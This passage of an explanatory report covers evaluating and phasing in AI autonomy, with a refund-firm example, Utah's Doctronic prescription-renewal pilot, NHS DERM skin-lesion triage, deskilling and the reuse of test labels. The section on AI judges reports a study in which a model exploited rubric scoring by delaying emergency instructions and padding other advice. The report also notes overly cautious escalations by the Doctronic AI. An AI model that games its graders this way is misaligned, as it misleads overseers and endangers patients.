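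1. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, and how often the method may accidentally exceed it.
2. Collect the AI's answers, its confidence and the human labels for a random set of cases.
3. Start with a very high threshold. Count the AI's errors among cases at or above it, and calculate the upper limit for the error rate.
4. Lower the threshold and repeat, as long as the upper limit stays within the acceptable rate.
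5. Use the last threshold that passed. If the AI's confidence is lower, ask a stronger model with its own threshold, or leave the case to a person.

The firm might obtain these results from 1,000 payments that the AI recommended.

| Confidence at least | Payments | Wrong | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 400 | 0 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 700 | 2 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 900 | 6 | 0.7% | 1.3% |
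| Any | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% | 2.3% |

With a maximum of 1 per cent, the firm should choose the 95 per cent threshold, which lets the AI make 70 per cent of these payments alone. The observed rate at the 90 per cent threshold is also below 1 per cent, but its upper limit isn't. Because the firm tests thresholds from highest to lowest and stops at the first failure, testing several doesn't increase its overall chance of choosing one that is too low.

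Jung and colleagues showed why the upper limit is necessary. They wanted AI judges to agree with people at least 85 per cent of the time on one set of chatbot conversations. When they chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed agreement rate, GPT-4 reached that target in only 54 per cent of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their full method, which starts with cheap models and moves to GPT-4 only when necessary, reached it in 91 per cent of splits, close to the 90 per cent it was designed to achieve. But it answered only 63 per cent of the cases.

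One method for improving confidence estimates ran each model once for each of several people, using examples of that person's labels, and averaged the results. Confidence fell when these simulated people disagreed. Real people also disagreed more on the cases that the method left unanswered.

The guarantee covers only agreement with human labels, so it doesn't rule out errors in the labels themselves. It holds on average across cases above the threshold, so the AI could still be confidently wrong about one type of product. It also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. The method still worked when Jung and colleagues chose the threshold using answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. That is encouraging, but the test didn't cover deliberate attempts to find the judge's weaknesses, which dishonest customers might make.

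### Dividing cases between the AI and people

A threshold based only on the AI's errors can be too strict or too loose, because it ignores how well clerks would decide the same claims. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, add that information. Let x be the AI's estimate of the probability that "pay" is the right answer, after adjusting the estimates so that they match how often "pay" really is right. The more likely answer is then right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees this estimate decides correctly. To maximise accuracy, the firm should let the AI decide when

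max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

Suppose the AI estimates a 98 per cent chance that its recommendation is right, and such recommendations are right 98 per cent of the time. If clerks who see the estimate are right on only 94 per cent of these claims, involving them lowers accuracy. If the estimate is 60 per cent and clerks are right 80 per cent of the time, a clerk should decide.

Agarwal and colleagues call V a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, the firm needs to know nothing else about how people respond to the AI. It doesn't have to work out whether clerks are overconfident or put in less effort when they see the AI's estimate, because V already includes the combined effect.

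They tested this in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true. They first estimated V, then used it to predict the accuracy of five ways of combining people and AI. A second stage tested all five, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's estimate, though hiding the estimate made almost no difference to accuracy.

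That last finding is useful to a firm that has only run an observer phase. Its clerks never saw the AI's estimates, so it can't calculate V directly, but it can calculate how often unassisted clerks were right at each level of AI confidence and use that to divide the claims. Clerks might still perform differently once they receive only difficult claims, so the firm would need to test the new arrangement.

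The experiment used ordinary internet participants and statements with established answers, and it treated all errors as equally bad. Under the same rule, the refund AI would refuse claims alone whenever it was confident enough. The firm might still want a clerk to make those refusals, because it would rarely find out when a refusal was wrong.

### Rules for promotion and demotion

Guidance on AI agents increasingly favours graduated autonomy, in which an agent earns more freedom by demonstrating reliability. This principle doesn't specify what counts as sufficient evidence or who should grant permission. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, proposes specific rules and presents a system for applying them.

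An agent first observes people without producing any output. It then writes drafts that a person reviews in full, later proposes actions that need approval, and finally acts alone while software monitors it. It moves through these stages separately for each skill, so it could pay refunds alone while still needing approval for emails.

The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a batch W that a person had to correct:

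ρ(W) = corrected outputs / all outputs in W

An agent needs only a person's permission to leave the observation stage. For each later promotion, its correction rate must be lower than it was three batches earlier and no higher than a fixed maximum. If a validated way of scoring quality exists, enough outputs must also reach the required score. A person must then authorise the promotion. The agent is demoted automatically if its correction rate becomes too high or its inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain its position, it must meet all the conditions again and receive new authorisation.

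Requiring a person to approve promotions but not demotions is sensible, because a mistaken demotion usually only creates some extra work. The requirement for improvement is harder to justify. An agent with no corrections in any batch can't improve on that record, so it would never be promoted. If batches are large, an agent whose true error rate stays the same will meet the requirement nearly half the time by chance. The refund firm would do better to replace the improvement requirement with an upper limit on the error rate.

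The paper provides little evidence that the rules work. Its pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and one language model scored the output of another. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the developers added material about a professional's methods, but the paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests. It reports no promotions or demotions, so the pilot didn't test the rules. Weber and Taneja describe the pilot as an illustration, not a general result.

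They also warn that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend planting errors from time to time to find out which. Mondaq likewise suggests that measuring how many errors reviewers catch may be as important as measuring how many the agent makes.

The firm can plant errors to measure how many reviewers catch, then adjust the correction rate to match. Suppose reviewers correct 1.8 per cent of the AI's refund decisions but catch 15 of 50 planted errors (30 per cent). If they catch real errors at the same rate and make no unnecessary corrections, the AI's true error rate is about 1.8 / 0.3, or 6 per cent. Without this adjustment, careless reviewing would help the AI qualify for promotion and then prevent the automatic demotion that should correct the mistake.

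## Prescribing in Utah and skin-cancer triage in England

Utah and the NHS in England have begun handing some medical decisions to AI in stages. In Utah, an AI from the company Doctronic decides whether patients may renew existing prescriptions, and in the first stage a physician must approve each renewal. In England, an AI called DERM assesses suspicious skin lesions, and some NHS services let it discharge patients without a dermatologist's review.

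### What Utah and Doctronic agreed

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that a company can test an AI product under supervision. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed this text in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

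The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then approves the renewal or sends the request to a physician.

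The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

Press accounts of phase one differ from the agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) gave similar versions. Under the agreement, the count is of patients across all drugs, as Healthesystems reported. The state can amend the plan in writing, but when it later described the phases in an April 2026 letter, it gave no count for each type of drug.

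The agreement's list sorts about 190 permitted drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 renewals in each class would mean at least 2,250 reviews. If 250 patients each renewed one drug instead, physicians would see fewer than two renewals per drug on average. Some classes might have only 20 renewals, and even if physicians found no errors in those 20, the true error rate for the class could be as high as 14 per cent.

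The number of renewals also differs from the number of patients, because one patient may renew several drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second prescription and sometimes a third. Those extra renewals add less evidence than the same number from new patients, since an error in one person's medical history can affect all of that person's renewals.

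Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, however, physicians must review every decision for the next 1,000 patients in that phase, and sampling begins only in phase three.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in phase one, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. The state could therefore wait until it sees the rate, say 91 per cent, before deciding whether that is high enough.

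### What the reviewing physicians saw

Phase one is closer to an advisory phase than to an observer phase. The reviewers must assess the AI's decision and reasoning, so they know what it recommended before they answer, and anchoring may raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also work for Doctronic, which writes in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that "one of our physicians" reviews every renewal. These physicians may be conscientious, but their employer needs good results to reach the next phase.

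The information available to the AI limits the reviewers too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) compares Surescripts with a full electronic health record from the patient's usual doctor. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A health record may also contain recent laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a specialist who has told the patient to stop taking a drug.

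Suppose a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it. The AI recommends renewing a drug that is now dangerous at the old dose, and the reviewer, who reads the same interview and pharmacy history, approves it. The pilot records this as agreement. A second or third physician with the same file would probably approve the renewal too.

The state's memo argues that ordinary practice has this problem too. Covering doctors often approve refills without much individual review, and most states let pharmacists give some emergency refills from dispensing history alone. That is a fair reason not to hold the AI to a higher standard. But the memo acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that long-term records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It recommends encouraging patients to share their records or book a free telehealth appointment, without requiring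 either.

The memo relies partly on the choice of drugs, because the list is supposed to exclude any that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memo also identifies kidney function as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. After public comments by members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards, the memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring current laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots. The rate at which reviewers agreed with the AI might not have revealed these problems, because they judged individual renewals of drugs the state had already allowed.

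### The earlier comparison on 500 urgent-care cases

Before the pilot, Doctronic compared its AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The top diagnosis matched in 81 per cent of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

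The second figure depends on a generous definition of a match. According to Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test*, evaluators found the plans "clinically compatible" in 496 cases, meaning that they would lead to similar results for the patient, even if the drugs differed. The top diagnoses differed in about 95 cases, so the evaluators still considered the plans compatible in at least 91 of those. That can be reasonable, because two viral infections may both call for rest and fluids, but it makes the figure a poor measure of whether the AI identified the illness.

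Experts also reviewed the cases in which the AI and the clinician gave different diagnoses, and judged the AI superior in 36.1 per cent of them. Reviewing only these cases can't reveal when both gave the same wrong diagnosis.

These results are only weak evidence about renewals. They suggest that the AI can question a patient and recommend a sensible treatment for a new complaint such as sinusitis. In a renewal, the treatment has already been chosen, and the AI has to notice any reason to stop or change it. Many renewals involve no such reason, so an AI could agree with physicians most of the time and still miss the few cases where the treatment should stop or change. A more relevant test would have run the AI on past renewal requests, including many that physicians had refused, and checked its answers against full health records.

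Fortune reported that the system "matches human clinician decisions 99.2% of the time" without saying that the figure applies only to treatment plans in urgent care, so a reader could easily mistake it for a result about prescription renewals.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results.

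The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases. Physicians considered 69 per cent of escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare reports these figures for clinical escalations, so they may leave out some of the 28 per cent. If they hold for all escalations, 1,000 requests would divide as follows.

| | Physician agrees | Physician disagrees | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
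| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

Overall agreement is therefore about 85 per cent. A program that recommended every renewal would agree with the physicians on about 74 per cent of requests, assuming they would have renewed the 87 prescriptions they thought the AI was too cautious about. On the same assumption, Cohen's kappa between the AI and the physicians is about 0.61. The AI clearly does better than approving everything, but by much less than one would expect from the 91 per cent figure.

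An unnecessary escalation delays a patient's medicine, while an unsound renewal could give the patient a harmful drug. The 65 requests for more information therefore matter more for safety, although they weren't necessarily AI errors, since some of those patients may have been safe to renew.

#### How 91 per cent became 97

When the first physician did not agree to a renewal, Doctronic asked a second. Fierce Healthcare reports that in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The data sheet treats this as ordinary disagreement between reviewers, and physicians do differ in how much information they want before renewing a drug.

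However, as in discrepant analysis, Doctronic rechecked only the disagreements, so the approval rate could rise but not fall. The second physicians approved about 43 of the 65 disputed renewals.

If physicians differ that much, some would also have questioned renewals that the first reviewer approved. Suppose second physicians had examined all 655 approved renewals and wanted more information on 5 per cent. Both physicians would then have approved only 86 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The actual figure could be higher or lower, and the published percentages are not enough to calculate it. Doctronic could estimate it by having second physicians also review a random sample of the approved renewals.

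The 97 per cent approval rate is also based on the information the AI had gathered, so it doesn't measure how many renewals would look wrong to someone with the patient's full record. The first physicians' requests for laboratory results suggest that this matters.

#### How much the sample can support

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for agreement on those 180 would be about 86 to 94 per cent.

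Rare harm is harder to rule out. If physicians with perfect information checked 180 renewals and found none that would cause harm, the true rate of harmful renewals could still be as high as 1.7 per cent. Phase two would bring the total to 1,250 patients. If each made one request and the recommendation rate stayed the same, there would be about 900 renewals, and finding none harmful would lower the limit to 0.3 per cent. But in phase two the physician reviews each decision after the prescription has gone out, so some patients may already have taken the drug.

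The safety reports so far are reassuring, within limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page with an update at about three months, reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic graded the cases where physicians disagreed with the AI and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Those grades cover only known disagreements. The absence of serious incidents also reflects the combined performance of the AI and the physicians, since a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

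The same update mentions that outsiders tested the system by trying to defeat it and found potential vulnerabilities. The state considers harm to typical users unlikely because of the pilot's safeguards. The findings still matter for later phases, because a patient who has learned which answers produce an approval will no longer meet a physician before getting the drug.

Doctronic may also change the AI before then. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, in response to escalations that physicians thought overly cautious. This could help patients, but the 91 per cent wouldn't automatically apply to the tuned version. The additional approvals would come from requests that the current version escalates, where mistakes are probably more common. The state says it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution. If Doctronic does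 tune the AI this way, physicians should review the newly approved kinds of request separately before the AI handles them alone.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, even though Doctronic's proposal had promised to share benchmark results with the board. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this judgment patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

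The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI assesses the same matters the board listed, and that a physician still approved every renewal. They also said that Phase Two could not begin until Phase One had shown consistent safety, and that they could modify or cancel the pilot.

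Physician approval is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, provided the physician has enough information to notice a problem. It answers the board's main objection less well, since that objection applies most strongly once physicians approve prescriptions only after they are issued, or not at all. The state invited the board to examine the agreement rates, but these came from reviewers who saw the AI's recommendation and lacked the patient's full record. The board would learn more if its own members decided a sample of requests with the health record but without seeing the AI's recommendation.

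The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. Seven months into the partnership, when the pilot was still in phase one, Fierce Healthcare reported that the state's AI office had started an independent review, which may provide some of that evidence, and had formed a joint working group with the board. The article gave no results from the review.

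Using new reviewers who are independent of the company would remove one reason to doubt the labels, but it wouldn't help much with missing information if they read the same files. It also wouldn't show how the AI performs for patients who would never choose to use it. The state acknowledges in its memo that the pilot's users have selected themselves in unknown ways.

### Stricter terms for an acne pilot

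Nolla's October 2026 acne pilot corrects some of these weaknesses. Two independent physicians review the first 100 patients, the AI must reach 95 per cent agreement, and the state must approve the next stage in writing. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, these terms set a pass mark in advance.

A sample of 100 is small for such a precise threshold. If the physicians agree with the AI on 95 patients, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true agreement rate runs from roughly 89 to 98 per cent. The result is consistent with an AI that differs from physicians on one patient in nine, or on only one in 50.

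Chance could therefore change who passes. Suppose at least 95 of the 100 answers must agree.

| True agreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 6% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |

An AI that exactly meets the standard would fail 38 per cent of the time, and one with a true agreement rate of 92 per cent would pass nearly one time in five. To be confident that the true rate is at least 95 per cent, the state needs a higher pass mark or more patients. With 100 patients, a one-sided 95 per cent test would allow only one disagreement.

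With two reviewers, how agreement is counted matters as much as the sample size. Suppose each physician agrees with the AI on 91 per cent of patients, and their disagreements are unrelated. The AI would pass if agreement from either physician were enough, because at least one would agree on 99 per cent of patients, but it would fail badly if both had to agree, because they would do so on only 83 per cent. A blind comparison with adjudicated labels would avoid this problem. The state should also count dangerous disagreements separately, because giving five patients a drug that is unsafe for them is more serious than giving five a slightly weak cream.

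A company that passes may continue under its pilot's terms, which other hospitals or states may not share. State approval isn't a judgment that the product works well. On its page about another pilot, with Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that entering into such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

### Discharging skin lesions in England

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses magnified photographs of skin lesions. NHS services use it for patients whose family doctors have urgently referred them for suspected skin cancer. Most do not have cancer, so an AI that could safely discharge some of them would give dermatologists more time for the rest.

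At first, a dermatologist checked the lesions that DERM proposed to discharge. The services call this check a second read. Some services have since moved to autonomous discharge, in which the patient can leave the cancer pathway without it. The autonomy applies only to discharges, since DERM still sends suspicious lesions to a dermatologist.

The second read protected patients and produced labels, but the labels had two weaknesses. If the queue contains only lesions that DERM considers harmless, the dermatologist knows the AI's answer before opening the photograph. The dermatologist also works from a photograph, so they may miss a cancer for the same reason DERM did, such as poor focus or an unusual appearance. An in-person examination would provide better evidence because the dermatologist could feel the lesion and compare it with the patient's other moles.

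A biopsy, in which a laboratory examines a piece of the lesion, would usually show whether the lesion is cancer. Doctors biopsy lesions they find suspicious, so discharged lesions rarely have biopsy results. Those results are needed to count the cancers that DERM wrongly discharges.

Suppose DERM assesses 10,000 lesions, of which 500 are cancers. It refers 6,000 lesions, including 480 of the cancers, and recommends discharging the other 4,000, including 20 cancers. A dermatologist's second read catches 12 of those 20. If doctors correctly diagnose every lesion DERM refers, its measured sensitivity depends on who checks the discharges. It is 100% if no one checks them and 97.6% (480 of 492) if the dermatologist does, while the true figure is 96% (480 of 500).

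| Check on proposed discharges | Cancers found | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biopsy of every lesion | 500 | 96.0% |
| Dermatologist's second read | 492 | 97.6% |
| None | 480 | 100% |

DERM performs identically in each row. Without the second read, its record looks perfect because nobody checks for the cancers it missed. Some patients with missed cancers will return when the lesion grows, but treatment may be harder by then.

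A high share of correct discharges can also be less impressive than it seems. In this example, 99.5 per cent of the lesions DERM discharges are harmless, but 95 per cent of lesions discharged at random would be too. Showing that fewer than one discharged lesion in 1,000 is a cancer would take about 3,000 discharged lesions with reliable outcomes and no cancers among them, by the rule of three.

In 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended DERM. The recommendation came from an early value assessment, which NICE uses for promising products whose evidence is still incomplete. NHS services can use DERM while they collect more evidence.

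The case for conditional use is that the alternative also carries risk. Dermatologists miss some cancers too, and a patient with melanoma may wait longer if people with harmless moles fill the urgent appointments. A fair comparison would count cancers missed or diagnosed late under both arrangements, but the NHS can't get that evidence from DERM's referrals alone, however many it collects.

Biopsying thousands of apparently harmless lesions would be hard to justify, since each biopsy leaves a wound and usually a scar. A service could instead offer in-person dermatology appointments to a random sample of the patients DERM would discharge, and mix them with patients DERM would refer so that the dermatologist doesn't know which are which. It could also search cancer records for everyone DERM has discharged. Those records would need to identify the original lesion, because a cancer found on a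 patient's back two years later doesn't show whether DERM was right about a mole on the arm.

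## Keeping the labels usable once the AI is acting

If an NHS service's dermatologists stop giving a second read to the cases DERM discharges, the service saves their time but no longer collects their answers. The refund firm would likewise lose independent human decisions on claims for goods under £50 if it let its AI pay them on its own. The AI's actions also change later cases and outcomes, the model or the policy changes, and people's own judgment may shift. Labels that were accurate when adjudicators wrote them therefore become a worse guide to how well the AI is doing now.

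### How the record goes out of date

When the AI pays a claim without a clerk, the firm has no independent decision to compare with the AI's. Clerks still decide the claims that the AI passes on, but those are the expensive or difficult ones, so the firm learns little from them about claims for cheap kettles. If someone fills the empty label column with the AI's own decisions, the AI will score 100 per cent even when it is wrong. A model trained on that column will learn the AI's mistakes as correct answers.

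The AI's actions also change which outcomes the firm can observe. During the observer phase, clerks refused 60 claims that the AI would have paid, so the warehouse never inspected those goods. When the AI pays such claims, the goods come back for inspection, and the firm gains labels it could not get before. Clerks also paid 40 claims that the AI would have refused, and the warehouse inspected those goods. If the firm lets the AI refuse such claims without a clerk's review, it loses those inspections, and a model retrained on the remaining ones may continue to refuse too many claims.

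Even good decisions can change later cases. Suppose the refund records lead the firm to drop a carrier that keeps breaking kettles. Honest claims for broken kettles become rarer, so a larger share of kettle claims are dishonest, and the old log makes them look safer than they now are. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* lists feedback loops among the problems that can arise after hospitals introduce an AI. It found only 18 studies on evaluating medical AI after development, and little direct evidence from live use.

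A new policy makes some old labels wrong. If the firm extends its refund deadline from 30 days to 60, for example, "refuse" may no longer be the right label for a claim made after 41 days. If a supplier replaces the AI's underlying model, the labels are still right, but the old scores don't measure how often the new model would match them.

### Whether people lose skill when an AI helps them

If clerks lose skill while working with the AI, their new decisions will make worse labels than their old ones. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The date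 of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---:|---:|
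| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower after adjustment for differences between the patients.

The table also shows how loss of skill could distort a comparison between people and AI. In the later period, the AI seems to add 2.9 points, but doctors using it still found adenomas less often than doctors had before it was introduced. That difference was not statistically significant. The refund firm could overrate its AI in the same way by comparing it with clerks who are out of practice.

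The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests the extra workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patients probably remain after adjustment. She also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

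*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no deskilling in 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. The study measured how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres before using an AI, while using it and after its removal. Between the first and last phases, the rate went from 28.3 to 27.2 per cent for experienced doctors and from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent for inexperienced ones. Neither change was significant, though some of the inexperienced doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

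Both results could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. Clerks who work alongside a refund AI are more like the Polish doctors, so the firm should measure whether its clerks' judgment is changing, even though there is only weak evidence that it will.

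### Why the same labels can't train and test the AI

The firm will want to use its labels to improve the AI, but it can't test the AI on the same labels. A program that stored 1,000 labelled claims and looked up the answers would score 100 per cent on them without being able to decide a new one. The firm should therefore train on some claims and test on others. All of a customer's claims should go in the same set, because the model could otherwise recognise the customer during testing.

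Even a separate test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out that developers often test many models on the same data and use each result to choose what to try next. Suppose the refund firm's developers test 20 versions on the same 300 claims. Each version is right on 93 per cent of claims overall, and their errors are unrelated. The best score among the 20 will be about 95.6 per cent on average, although the version that gets it is no better than the others.

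*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found this effect in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. In a simulation, privately testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real ranking showed that submitting several variants could help a developer even when the underlying models were identical.

Small gains in validation score are the least reliable. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested updates to prediction models on data that had not been used to choose them. If developers accepted every update that improved the validation score, between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of the accepted updates were no better than the old model, or worse. The share was 38 to 64 per cent for gains of half a percentage point or less, and 0 to 4 per cent for gains above two points.

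Sunaryono's remedy divides the available labels into three parts. It chooses an update using two parts, tests it on the third, and repeats this so that each part is used once for testing. It accepts the update only if the lower limit for the gain exceeds a fixed margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7 per cent, but the rule will also reject some small but real improvements.

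Another remedy limits what developers learn from each test. Dwork and colleagues designed a method that usually only confirms that a model's results on the test set are close to its results in training. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues reveal only whether a version passed. A pass and a fail can still lead developers to different next versions, so the method counts every test they might reach. With five rounds, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible tests.

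The simplest correction divides a 5 per cent risk of approving a bad version equally among the 31 tests, which leaves 0.16 per cent for each. The refund firm would then need about 640 payments without an error, instead of 299, to show that fewer than 1 per cent of payments are wrong. Feng and colleagues reduce the number needed by passing an approved version's share of the risk on to later tests and by accounting for the similarity between versions.

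### Labels written by another AI

Human labels are expensive, so the firm might ask a second AI to write them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses this practice in medicine. If a team keeps whichever version an AI judge scores highest, or trains a model on the judge's verdicts, the judge's errors can enter the system that the judge was supposed to measure.

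In their example, an AI writes a note about a medical visit but leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up advice, the note passes, and selection or training may make the omission more common. Adding the missing criterion may not be enough. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs were good at detecting added or altered facts but little better than chance at detecting when facts had been removed.

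The same thing could happen with messages about refunds. Suppose version A makes 60 errors in 1,000 messages, of which 40 are wrong amounts and 20 are missing return deadlines. Version B makes 80 errors, of which 20 are wrong amounts and 60 are missing deadlines. A judge that detects only wrong amounts will count 40 errors for A and 20 for B, so the firm will choose B even though it makes more errors overall.

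Training gives a model more chances to exploit such gaps. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a model earned points for each medical criterion it met, so it could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice. When judged on physicians' criteria that were kept out of training, its answers were less appropriate than they had been before that training.

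Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a matched comparison for anyone who claims that a judge's labels can replace clinicians' labels.

1. Take two copies of the same base model.
2. Train one on the judge's labels and the other on labels that clinicians wrote or independently adjudicated. Keep the cases, number of labels, training method and computing power the same.
3. Evaluate both under the same conditions, using clinical measures independent of the judge.
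4. Accept the judge's labels only if the model trained on them is not worse by more than a clinically justified margin.

None of the judge-trained clinical models they reviewed had passed a prospective test of this kind. The test's obvious drawback is that it requires the human labels the judge was meant to make unnecessary. A developer could still save money if one comparison justified using the judge on many later cases, as long as the judge and the task stayed the same. A hospital that buys a finished model can't train a matched one, so they recommend that the hospital compare the purchased model with current care and ask the vendor where its labels came from.

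The article reports no new data, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints. It presents its requirements as proposals that need testing, and one author co-founded a company that builds infrastructure for autonomous clinical AI. But its basic argument needs little new evidence, because a judge that misses an error can't show that training has removed it.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to keep getting independent answers is to send a random share of claims to clerks who don't know what the AI would do. If the AI pays 50,000 claims a year, a 2 per cent share is 1,000 claims, which would take clerks about 83 hours at five minutes each. Adjudicators would also have to spend time on them, and the customers would wait longer for their money. The firm should normally act on the clerks' answers, and accept some of their mistakes, because clerks may take less care if they know their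 decisions don't count.

The sampled claims should look like ordinary work. If the AI handles all the other cheap claims, a clerk who receives one can guess that it is a check and that the AI would have paid it. This brings back the anchoring that the first comparison avoided. To prevent this, the firm can mix the sampled claims with cheap claims that the AI was unsure about.

With a 2 per cent sample, the firm will be slow to notice changes in the error rate. If wrong payments rise from 1 to 3 per cent, the firm should expect errors among its 250 sampled payments a quarter to rise from two or three to seven or eight. If it investigates whenever it finds at least six, it will notice the change in the first quarter about 76 per cent of the time, but it will also investigate about 4 per cent of normal quarters. By the end of the first quarter, the AI will have made about 375 wrong payments,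 so the firm still needs a spending cap even if it automatically demotes the AI based on this sample. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest cumulative-sum charts, which add up small departures from the expected rate over time.

To find out whether the clerks have changed, the firm can repeat the test it used on reviewers, adding invented claims with known answers to the clerks' queue. It must replace any that clerks start to recognise and prevent its software from paying them. With 100 of these test claims, a fall from 90% to 82% correct could still be chance, but with 400 it probably isn't. The firm also can't use old test claims to check whether clerks recognise new kinds of fraud.

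When the firm keeps a test set untouched, it gives up the improvement it could have gained by training on that data. The set also stops being independent once its results guide revisions. The firm can use a set for one release decision, then move it into training and set aside a new one from the latest blind sample.

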